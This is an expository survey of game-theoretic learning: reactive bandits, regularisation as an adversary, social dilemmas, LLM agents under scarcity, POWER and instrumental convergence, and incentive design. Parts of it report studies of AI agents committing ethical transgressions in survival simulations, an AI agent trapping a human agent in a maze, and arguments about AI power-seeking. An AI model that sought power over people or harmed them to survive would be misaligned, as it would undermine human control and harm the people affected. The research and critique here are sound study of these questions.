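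| Bandit | β | Arm 1, pulled for certain | Arm 2, pulled for certain | Fixed schedule | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, friend | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| C, foe | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| D, stronger foe | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

A learner with a very large α can choose freely. Against bandit C, there is an equilibrium in which this learner pulls arm 1 about 30% of the time and the bandit fills each arm equally often. The learner pulls arm 2 more often because the bandit's habits favour that arm, but it still earns only 0.5, no more than it would by flipping a coin.

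The equilibrium strategy need not be the learner's best one against an environment that reacts. Here the learner could do slightly better by committing to pull arm 1 with probability 0.4. Bandit C then fills arm 1 with probability 0.449, and the learner earns 0.510. At equilibrium each side takes the other's strategy as given, but a learner that knows β can account for how the bandit will respond to a change.

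The gap can be larger with a friend. If the learner always pulls arm 1, bandit B fills arm 1 64% of the time, so switching to arm 2 for one round looks like a mistake. But always pulling arm 2 is also an equilibrium, and it earns 0.80. A learner that has settled on arm 1 has to keep pulling arm 2 long enough for the bandit to respond to get the extra reward.

### Risky arms and flipped labels

If the arms give varying rewards, the best arm can depend on how friendly or hostile the environment is. Ortega and Legg used a bandit with four arms whose rewards were roughly Gaussian. The means rose from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest mean was also the most predictable. They varied β from −3 to 3 and kept the learner's α fixed at 30.

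Near β = 0, the learner mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. As β increased, its strategy became deterministic and it switched to arms with higher variance. A foe made it spread its pulls over several arms.

A property of the normal distribution explains both results. If the learner pulls an arm with probability $p$, the environment's best response moves that arm's mean from μ to

$$\mu+\beta\,p\,\sigma^2.$$

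A wide distribution is easy to shift because it already gives a fair amount of probability to high and low payoffs. With a friend at β = 0.5, a learner earns an average of $-0.2+0.5\times4=1.8$ by always pulling the widest arm, compared with $0.2+0.5\times1=0.7$ by always pulling the arm with the highest mean.

With a foe the shift goes the other way, and the arms the learner pulls most lose most for a given variance. The learner therefore mixes until every arm it uses has the same reduced mean. At β = −3, for a learner with unlimited α, the formula gives 50% of pulls to the most predictable arm and 26%, 15% and 9% to the others in order of increasing variance. A weak foe doesn't force any mixing. Down to about β = −0.13, the best arm remains best even after the foe has lowered its mean. (The experiment used truncated distributions on a grid of values, so its numbers would differ a little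 from these.)

In the other experiment, a learner sorted 25 points on a square grid into two classes. It chose one of 625 straight-line classifiers, or a probability distribution over them, and the environment chose the labels in the same way. The reward was the number of points the learner classified correctly. Ortega and Legg first trained the learner on labels that came mostly from one classifier, then held the learner's strategy fixed and made the environment hostile.

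The foe mislabelled points near the boundary between the classes at β = −0.1 and flipped the labels nearly everywhere at β = −1. When Ortega and Legg let the learner react, with α = 10, it scored considerably better by randomising its classifier slightly, which kept the foe from flipping all the labels. With a friend at β = 1, the learner and the friend both moved to sharp, nearly identical boundaries.

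A β of −1 hurt the classifier badly but the bandit only mildly, because the effect of β depends on the units of reward. The factor in the best response is $e^{\beta U}$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The bandit's reward ranges from 0 to 1, so β = −1 can change the odds between two moves by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. The classifier's reward is the number of correct points, which can reach 25, so the same β can change the odds far more. Saying that one environment is twice as hostile as another therefore means little unless both use the same reward scale.

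### Estimating the attitude from experience

The learner in these experiments knows β, but Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015), in *Reactive bandits with attitude*, had already studied one that must learn it. They solved the long-run problem for bandits with any number of Gaussian arms and showed that the fully hostile limit matches the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Their learner estimates β with Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible values. Before each round, the learner draws a value at random from this distribution and plays the best strategy for it. After the round, it updates the distribution.

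The best-response formula gives the probabilities used in the updates. Suppose the baseline is known to be (0.4, 0.6) and β is equally likely to be 1 (friend), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (foe). A learner that commits to arm 1 for ten rounds then wins each round with probability 0.64, 0.40 or 0.20, respectively. If it wins exactly two of the ten rounds, then by Bayes' rule the environment is a foe with probability about 71%, indifferent with probability 28% and a friend with probability 1%.

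Ortega, Kim and Lee's poster for their 2015 paper reports that, in tests with Gaussian arms, the learner quickly found the environment's true attitude and its mixed strategy converged to the optimal one. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that favours arms whose payoffs are still uncertain, did not converge to the right mixture. It was developed for indifferent bandits, where no mixture is needed.

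Safe play can prevent the learner from finding out which kind of bandit it faces. If the learner chooses by coin flip, bandits A to D all stay at the same baseline, so it can't tell them apart however many rounds it plays. The learner has to be somewhat predictable to get any evidence about β, and this loses reward if the bandit is a foe. Thompson sampling takes this risk automatically, because it sometimes draws a positive β and acts as though the bandit were a friend.

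Friendliness or hostility is also harder to measure when the baseline is unknown. If a learner always pulls arm 1 and wins 20% of the time, it may be facing a foe with β = −1 and baseline 0.4, or an indifferent bandit that fills arm 1 20% of the time. The learner can distinguish them by choosing arms with a coin flip for a while, because the foe will return to filling arm 1 40% of the time and the indifferent bandit won't change. More rounds of always pulling arm 1 won't distinguish them.

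This comparison between strategies is the basis of the other test that Ortega and Legg suggest. It asks whether the environment's move still depends on the learner's strategy π once the action is known. The quantity to estimate is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(\pi; z \mid x)=\sum_{\pi,x,z} p(\pi,x,z)\,\log\frac{p(z\mid x,\pi)}{p(z\mid x)}.$$

This quantity is zero for a non-reactive environment in the one-round game. A positive value means the environment has information about the strategy that it could not have gotten from the action alone.

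Suppose a learner facing bandit D chooses its arm by coin flip in half of its rounds and always pulls arm 1 in the rest, and the bandit knows which strategy is in use. When the learner pulls arm 1, the reward is there 40% of the time under coin flipping and 8% of the time under the fixed choice. Over all rounds, the mutual information is about 0.075 bits per round, while with bandit A it would be zero. The learner can run this test without knowing the baseline or having a model of β. It can tell a friend from a foe by the direction in which the rewards moved, but not by the mutual information alone.

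The test is harder to apply to a longer interaction because past actions affect later results. Suppose the can-collecting robot can't see how many cans are left in the office. A robot that has searched a lot will find fewer cans on its next search, even if nobody is paying attention to it, so the test would wrongly detect a reaction. Conditioning on the full history of actions prevents this error, but the test would then also miss the gridworld's foe, which predicts the learner only from its past choices. It would detect only environments that have another source of information about the learner's strategy, such as access to its code.

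### Regularisation as an imagined adversary

The same mathematics appears in many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. Engineers often add a penalty that discourages a policy from becoming too deterministic or from moving too far from a reference policy, usually to encourage exploration. They call this regularisation. In the one-round game it corresponds to setting β to 0, which leaves

$$\max_P\ \sum_x P(x)\,r(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q),$$

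where $Q$ is the reference policy and $r(x)$ is the expected reward for action $x$. Nobody is reacting to the learner in this problem. Ortega and Lee showed that its solution is nevertheless the policy that a learner would choose against an imaginary adversary who lowers the rewards of its actions and pays an exponentially growing penalty for doing so.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which changes such an adversary may make. If it takes $\Delta r(x)$ off the reward for each action, with negative values for increases, then its choices must satisfy

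$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\alpha\,\Delta r(x)}\le 1.$$

For a single step, the guarantee takes two lines to derive. For any policy $P$ and any permitted change,

$$\alpha\sum_x P(x)\Delta r(x)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{Q(x)e^{\alpha\Delta r(x)}}{P(x)}\le\log\sum_x Q(x)e^{\alpha\Delta r(x)}\le 0.$$

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The adversary can therefore lower the learner's expected reward by at most $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)/\alpha$, which is the regularisation penalty. It can lower the reward by exactly this amount by choosing $\Delta r(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. The penalised reward therefore equals the worst-case reward, so the same policy maximises both.

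One of the paper's examples has two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and a reference policy that picks each half the time. At α = 1, the best regularised policy takes the better action with probability 0.574. The adversary's worst permitted change lowers the first reward by 0.139 and raises the second by 0.161, so both become 0.961. The learner is then indifferent between the two actions, as at an equilibrium. The table gives the results for weaker and stronger regularisation.

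| α | Probability of the better action | Expected reward, no adversary | Guaranteed reward | Upper limit on the cut to one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.086 | 1.036 | 0.069 |

A learner that always takes the better action would earn 1.1 without an adversary. At α = 1, an adversary could use the permitted changes to lower this to just above 0.407.

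Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result for problems with many steps. For any objective that is concave in how often the learner visits each state-action pair, there is a worst-case reward function under which the regularised policy is optimal in the ordinary sense. For soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards randomness, the adversary's penalty rises exponentially with the distance from the original rewards.

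A policy can be optimal under the worst-case reward and still always take the worse action. In the two-action example, the worst-case reward is 0.961 for both actions, so every policy is optimal under it. The regularised policy differs from the others because it also earns at least 0.961 under every other permitted change.

The guarantee also depends on how the penalty is written. Rewarding entropy, a measure of randomness, produces the same policy as penalising distance (KL divergence) from a uniform reference, but it adds a constant to the objective. At α = 1, the entropy version of the example has a value of 1.654, which is higher than the reward for either action. No policy could achieve that value under the original rewards, so they can't be in the set that the entropy version protects against. Brekelmans and colleagues trace some puzzling earlier conclusions about entropy regularisation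 to this difference and use the KL penalty to avoid them.

The set of permitted changes excludes much of what an actual foe could do. It rules out any change that lowers every reward at once, because each exponential would then be above 1. In a gridworld with +5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water, Brekelmans and colleagues found that the adversary lowered the reward for stepping into the goal but raised the reward for moving towards the water. An actual foe would have no reason to compensate the learner by raising a reward.

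The analysis also holds the transition probabilities fixed, so it doesn't cover an adversary who blocks the robot's charging dock. The reference policy matters too, because the reward for an action with reference probability $Q(x)$ can fall by at most $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{Q(x)}$. An engineer who chooses α and the reference policy to improve exploration therefore also chooses which attacks the learner can withstand, possibly without examining them.

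### Changing attitudes and longer games

Ortega and Legg defined attitude for a single round and acknowledged that learning it from past rounds requires further assumptions, such as that the environment stays the same. A foe has an obvious reason to violate that assumption. Suppose a bandit with baseline (0.4, 0.6) acts as a friend with β = 1 for 100 rounds and then as a foe with β = −1. A learner that considers only these two possibilities and always pulls arm 2 wins about 80 of the first 100 rounds, which puts the odds in favour of a friend at about $e^{41}$ to 1. After the bandit turns hostile, the odds take about 87 more rounds to return to even, and the learner earns an average of only 0.36 per round in the meantime.

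The deception doesn't benefit the bandit in this example, because the learner gains about 30 more rewards than a coin flipper in the friendly phase and loses about 13 in the hostile phase before it detects the change. But if each later reward was worth three times as much and the bandit placed them with the same probabilities, the learner would do worse than the coin flipper overall. The learner can infer little from low-stakes rounds about how the bandit will behave when the stakes rise. Giving less weight to old evidence would help it detect the change sooner, but would also make it slower to trust a bandit that really is friendly.

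Access to another agent's internal workings would help measure how friendly or hostile it is, but *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that agents in adversarial settings may have an incentive to conceal how they work. The paper instead fits a model of each agent's policy to the actions that agent has taken so far. A patient opponent can exploit this method too.

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (*Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, 2018) extended the signed parameter, β, to games with many states. They wanted computer opponents that human players could beat, and β let them adjust an opponent continuously from hostile through random to cooperative. They defined the value of a state by adding KL penalties for both sides to the usual discounted reward, and stated that repeated updates converge to a unique solution, as with Shapley's method. They also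 estimated an unknown opponent's β by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed moves most probable, and used this method to balance games of Pong.

Their formula for computing the values, however, has the opponent respond to each action separately:

$$Q_{\mathrm{learner}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_b \rho(b\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a,b)},$$

where ρ is the opponent's baseline policy and $b$ its action. This amounts to letting the opponent see the action before it moves. In the matching game with a uniform baseline and β = −1, both sides do best to flip a coin, and the game is worth 0 to the learner by the paper's own definition. The formula gives −0.43 instead, and it approaches −1 as the opponent gets stronger. A learner that relied on it could accept a certain loss of 0.3 to avoid a game worth 0. An opponent that responds only to the current action is also no longer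 reactive in Ortega and Legg's sense.

Some later work on long games covers only the hostile side of the scale. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) proves that the regularised value is unique in a two-player zero-sum game. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) varies how rational an adversary is while the learner trains, and its tests include a simulated hopping robot. In both papers the other player is an adversary by design, so the learner never has to work out the sign of β.

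Even a correct estimate of β may describe another agent poorly, because the objective $J$ includes only the learner's reward and the environment's habits, not any other interests the agent has. A supplier, for example, wants its customer to stay in business but also to pay as much as possible. It will act as a friend when the customer is close to bankruptcy and as a foe when they negotiate a price. A single β fitted to both situations could be near zero, even though the supplier reacts strongly in each. Predicting whether the supplier will help or hinder the customer requires knowing what it stands to gain.

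## How payoffs and shared resources make agents allies or rivals

Many agents are like the supplier, partly on the learner's side and partly against it. If both agents' payoffs are known, a little arithmetic separates the two parts. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, do this for any game with two players. If the matrix $A$ holds the first player's payoffs and $B$ holds the second player's, then

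$$(A,B)=\Big(\frac{A+B}{2},\,\frac{A+B}{2}\Big)+\Big(\frac{A-B}{2},\,\frac{B-A}{2}\Big).$$

The first game on the right is a common-payoff game and the second is zero-sum.

### The prisoner's dilemma in two parts

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The table splits a standard version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The learner's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Learner | Other player | Payoffs | Common part, to each | Zero-sum part |
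|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperation is dominant in the common part, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, while defection is dominant in the zero-sum part. A learner that switches from cooperation to defection always gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part. In the common part, it loses 0.5 if the other player cooperates and 1.5 if the other player defects. The gain is larger than the loss in both cases, so two self-interested players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

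Kalai and Kalai use the decomposition to define a cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, for each player. It is the highest payoff in the common part plus the player's minimax value in the zero-sum part. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is 3 + 0 = 3 for each player. The Friend and Foe rules use only the learner's own payoffs and would give values of 5 and 1, respectively, for the same game. The learner would get 5 only if its partner kept cooperating while the learner defected.

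The zero-sum part matters more if the players are unequal. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog sellers who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first seller earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Each seller does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second seller went to the airport instead, they would earn $600 and $80. Their total would rise from $400 to $680, but the second seller would earn $20 less.

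The common part of this game is worth $340 to each seller. The zero-sum part is worth $100 to the first seller and −$100 to the second. Adding the two parts gives coco values of $440 and $240. The first seller takes the beach and pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

This solution assumes that utility is transferable, meaning the players can pay each other and a dollar is worth the same to both. It also assumes that they can make binding agreements and are neutral towards risk. Kalai and Kalai show that, under these conditions, only the coco value meets five requirements. These include that the players' total is as high as possible and that an extra option never lowers the value for the player who receives it. The method doesn't extend directly to larger groups, because the minimax solution it uses is defined only for two players.

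The coco value is what a fair arbiter would award. It doesn't predict what two learners will do on their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each still gains by defecting unless somebody changes the payoffs, for instance by rewarding cooperation.

The decomposition also depends on the scale used to compare the two players' payoffs. If all of the other player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are doubled, its preferences don't change, and it still defects whatever the learner does. But the common part is now 4.5 for mutual cooperation and 5 when the learner cooperates and the other player defects, so the best outcome for the pair by this measure is one in which the learner gets nothing. If the players can't make payments to each other, there may be no correct exchange rate between their payoffs, and so no single answer to how much of the game is conflict.

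### Fighting over apples and hunting together

A payoff table treats cooperation as a single move, whereas a robot or a game-playing program has to learn it as a long series of small ones. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied how this changes the problem. They started from the usual definition of a social dilemma. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $S$ for cooperating with a defector and $T$ for defecting against a cooperator. A game is a social dilemma if

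$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,$$

and if at least one of two temptations is present: greed ($T>R$) or fear ($P>S$). The first and third conditions together make mutual cooperation the best outcome in the common part of the game. Greed means that the zero-sum gain from defecting against a cooperator exceeds the common loss, and fear means the same for defecting against a defector.

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run returns satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues sorted policies into the two sets by measuring behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies with intermediate measurements can belong to neither set.

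In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples in a gridworld. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while after two hits. The hits themselves don't change either agent's reward. Each agent was a separate deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) that treated the other agent as part of its environment. The researchers trained the agents for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, and varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removal lasted.

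The agents fired more often when apples were scarcer and when removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that an agent can collect at most one apple per step, that $g$ new apples appear per step, and that two agents share them equally. If $g$ is 2 or more, each agent is already collecting as fast as it can, so it gains nothing by removing the other. If $g$ is between 1 and 2, a removal raises the attacker's income from $g/2$ to 1. Suppose also that an attack takes 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. The attack then pays only if the removal lasts more than

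$$10\times\frac{g/2}{1-g/2}\ \text{steps},$$

which is 10 steps at $g=1$, 30 at $g=1.5$ and 190 at $g=1.9$. Leibo and colleagues found the same kind of limit. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents didn't learn to attack, however much weight they gave to future rewards.

Each agent earned reward only for its own apples. The agents became rivals because each took apples the other could have had, even though nobody had programmed them to harm each other.

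To classify the dilemma, the researchers paired agents trained under peaceful and harsh conditions in every combination and recorded the average returns in payoff tables. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because an agent that removes its rival gets all the apples. Fear was present because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

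In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Raising the team reward or widening the distance led to more joint captures. The agents found they could cooperate either by meeting first and hunting as a pair or by having one find the prey and wait for the other. The payoff tables for Wolfpack included prisoner's dilemmas as well as games with only greed or only fear.

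The agents' design also affected whether they cooperated. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. Agents with larger networks, however, were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks helping agents learn the more complex behaviour in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff table could not have predicted the opposite effects of network size, since both games can produce the same table.

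### Language models under different stakes and scarcity

In more recent experiments, the agents are language models, which usually act on a written description of the game instead of learning from its rewards. Their behaviour follows the payoffs less closely. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas defected very often when the stakes were very low. The stakes were changed by multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor, which leaves the best responses unchanged and so should not affect an agent that only wants the highest payoff. Many models also reversed their behaviour when the prompts changed from English to Vietnamese.

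In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models played two games. In one, they shared out network resources. In the other, a Cournot game, they acted as competing firms that each decide how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price. The models tended to cooperate instead of settling on a Nash equilibrium when the prompts covered several rounds and the context was not zero-sum. Firms in a Cournot game cooperate by producing less, which keeps the price up. This helps the firms but harms their customers, so a learner that buys from them would have reason to treat them as adversaries.

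Scarcity can also make agents hinder each other without any hostility. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them. The models knew neither the limit nor how many others there were. If each of seven agents flips a coin, they overload a resource with room for one 94% of the time, and a resource with room for six less than 1% of the time. When the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting each learn from its rewards increased overloads, while the formation of groups among the models reduced them. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters and came from old families such as GPT-2, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

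In simulated societies of language models, scarcity has had no consistent effect on how they treat each other or how well they do:

- In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with plentiful food had an aggression score of 0.093, higher than in most other conditions, and moderate scarcity improved coordination. Aggression was highest, at 0.12, among agents that couldn't see the plans and records left by others.
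- *The Energy Society* (2026) describes what happened when the number of paid jobs fell from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small models lasted to the end. In the cooperative setting, two agents earned more per unit of energy spent than they had with 12 jobs, perhaps because good jobs were easier to spot in a shorter list.
- In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvested a shared resource after prompts had made them either altruistic or selfish. When the resource grew back quickly, smaller models often survived longer if they were selfish. The altruistic ones sometimes harvested too little and starved.

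Differences between models may matter more. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), some models committed almost no ethical transgressions and others committed up to 36 per simulation, even with abundant resources. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The networks in Gathering learned only from the reward for collecting apples, but a language model also has habits from its earlier training. Anyone who wants to know whether it will be an ally or a rival therefore probably has to test that particular model, in the language it will work in.

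### Rivalry between agents with unrelated goals

The agents in Gathering want the same apples. Agents that want quite different things can still get in each other's way, because many goals require the same means, such as money, space or freedom of movement. This tendency of different goals to favour the same means is called instrumental convergence. Researchers have tried to measure it with a quantity called POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. For an agent that chooses one action $a$, and whose reward function $r$ comes from a distribution $D$ of possible goals, it is

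$$\mathrm{POWER}_D=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\Big[\max_a r(a)\Big].$$

An agent's POWER is the reward it could expect to attain, averaged over the goals it might have. If the reward for each action is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent with $n$ actions has a POWER of $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 with one action, 0.67 with two and 0.9 with nine.

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the definition to several players. (The names are pseudonyms of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner.) Each player $i$ has a type $t_i$, drawn at random, which determines its goal. With the other players' strategies $\sigma_{-i}$ held fixed,

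$$\mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big],$$

where $f_i$ is the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$. Their theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ for every combination of types and actions. In such a game,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma)\ \ge\ c,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best action earns at least as much as the strategy it is actually using, and the rewards from the actual strategies add up to $c$. The sums can be equal only if every player is already using a best response.

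In the zero-sum matching game, the learner goes left with probability $x$ and the other agent goes left with probability $y$. The learner's POWER is $|2y-1|$ and the other agent's is $|2x-1|$. If both always go left, each has a POWER of 1, because each has an action that wins every round against the other's current strategy. If both flip coins, each has a POWER of 0. As the players correct their mistakes, they leave each other fewer opportunities, until their total POWER is fixed and one can gain POWER only if the other loses it.

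Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, found it odd that total POWER is higher the worse everybody plays. Turner replied that this reflects something real, since weak play gives opponents more opportunities. But POWER doesn't predict what the players will receive, since both agents in the matching game can have a POWER of 1 even though their rewards always add up to 0.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents with unrelated goals, because a constant sum rules them out. Each player's reward depends on its own type and on everybody's actions. If types vary independently, one player's goal can change while the other players' goals and all the actions stay the same. The total then stays at $c$ only if the change doesn't affect that player's reward. In the comments, Stavrianos called it a conjecture that, in games generally, one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss.

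### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested two agents with unrelated goals in a maze with 31 cells. Agent H represented a human and agent A a powerful AI system. Each state was a pair of positions, so there were 31 × 31 = 961 states. The researchers drew each agent's reward for every state at random between 0 and 1, independently of the other agent's rewards, and repeated this for many pairs of reward functions.

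For each pair, they first found an optimal policy for H in a fixed environment. They then froze that policy and found the best policy for A against it, on the assumption that an AI system would learn much faster than a human. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER in every state. For H this was

$$\mathrm{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_H(s)-R_H(s)\big],$$

where $V_H$ is H's discounted return once A has adapted to it, and $R_H(s)$ is the reward for the current state. The fraction in front turns the return into an average reward per future step.

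The researchers measured how the two agents' POWER correlated across states. A negative correlation means that states good for one agent's prospects tend to be bad for the other's.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations were negative, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. In one pair of states, H stood in the same place while A stood either in a corridor or at a junction, where it could move in more directions. With a short horizon and the agents allowed to share a cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in the corridor and 0.653 when A was at the junction.

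Barring the agents from sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed. Each lost freedom of movement when the other stood next to it, so both benefited from keeping apart. Far-sighted agents became more opposed because A could now trap H in a dead end, and A's POWER was highest in the states where it could do this. The advantage of trapping H appeared fairly suddenly as $\gamma$ rose above 0.9. In Gathering, too, agents that cared more about the future were more inclined to get a rival out of the way.

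If the two agents had identical rewards, their POWER would be the same in every state and the correlation would be 1. The correlation must cross zero somewhere between unrelated and identical goals, so in this maze the agents' goals would have to overlap somewhat before their prospects stopped conflicting.

### How much these results predict

The negative correlations depend heavily on the choice of possible goals. The agents in the first column of the table could share a cell, but they still conflicted because each agent's rewards depended on where both of them stood. When A moved towards a state it liked, it also moved H out of states that H liked. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, H's POWER would have depended only on H's position and A's only on A's, and the correlation over all 961 states would have been exactly zero. Most people have no preference about where a stranger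 stands, as long as the stranger isn't in the way. The trap in the dead end is better evidence of rivalry over a shared resource, because a blocked exit obstructs most goals that H might have.

The order of learning also puts H at a disadvantage, because H can't respond once A has adapted to it. And all these policies are optimal for their rewards, while real systems are trained imperfectly. Turner has since added a note above Stavrianos's text on his website, saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He argues that reward shapes what a network learns to do, but that the network doesn't necessarily end up pursuing it. The Gathering results are some evidence that trained agents do become rivals over a resource they both need, but the maze results show only what would be optimal.

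Philosophers have questioned the larger argument that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for most goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes its appeal to instrumental convergence. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. He proves this for any distribution of goals that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no set of goals, and excludes agents indifferent between all outcomes.

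Few real choices are that simple, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His counterexample works with three or more outcomes. With ten, an agent in the first position can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

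| Agent's goals | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what goals the agents tend to have. POWER avoids this problem only by fixing a distribution of goals from the start.

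Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal has reason to seek such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice.

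Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. He imagines a group ordering a pizza, where everyone likes the same toppings and would go along with any suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because each can then be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself also has reason to take it from others.

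## Paying other agents to cooperate

An incentive designer changes other agents' payoffs. The designer can be an outsider, such as the manager of a computer network, or one of the agents in the game. Buying good behaviour can be expensive, but in some games a believable promise of payment is enough, and the designer never has to pay.

### Promises that go unpaid

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which first appeared in 2004, studies a designer that can influence players only by promising them extra money for certain outcomes. The designer can't change the rules, forbid an action or fine anyone, but the players trust it to pay. The theory assumes that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

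Suppose two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server earns 6 and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, but if they share a server, each earns half as much. The designer wants them to use different servers, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast server and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now earns more on the fast server whether agent 2 chooses the fast server (13 instead of 4) or the slow one (6 instead of 2). Agent 2 earns more on the slow server whether agent 1 chooses the fast server (4 instead of 3) or the slow one (12 instead of 6). They therefore choose different servers, and the designer doesn't have to make either payment.

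Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promises a k-implementation if the designer pays at most $k$ in total when the players respond as intended. For a single target outcome $z$, the lowest possible price is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big),$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s original payoff and $z_{-i}$ is what the target requires of the others. Paying a player for anything other than $z_i$ is a waste, so the designer pays only for $z_i$. For each thing that the others might do, the payment has to cover whatever player $i$ could gain by switching. If the others do play $z_{-i}$, the designer really pays this amount, which gives the formula. In all other cases the promise goes unpaid as long as everyone plays the target, so it can be as generous as necessary.

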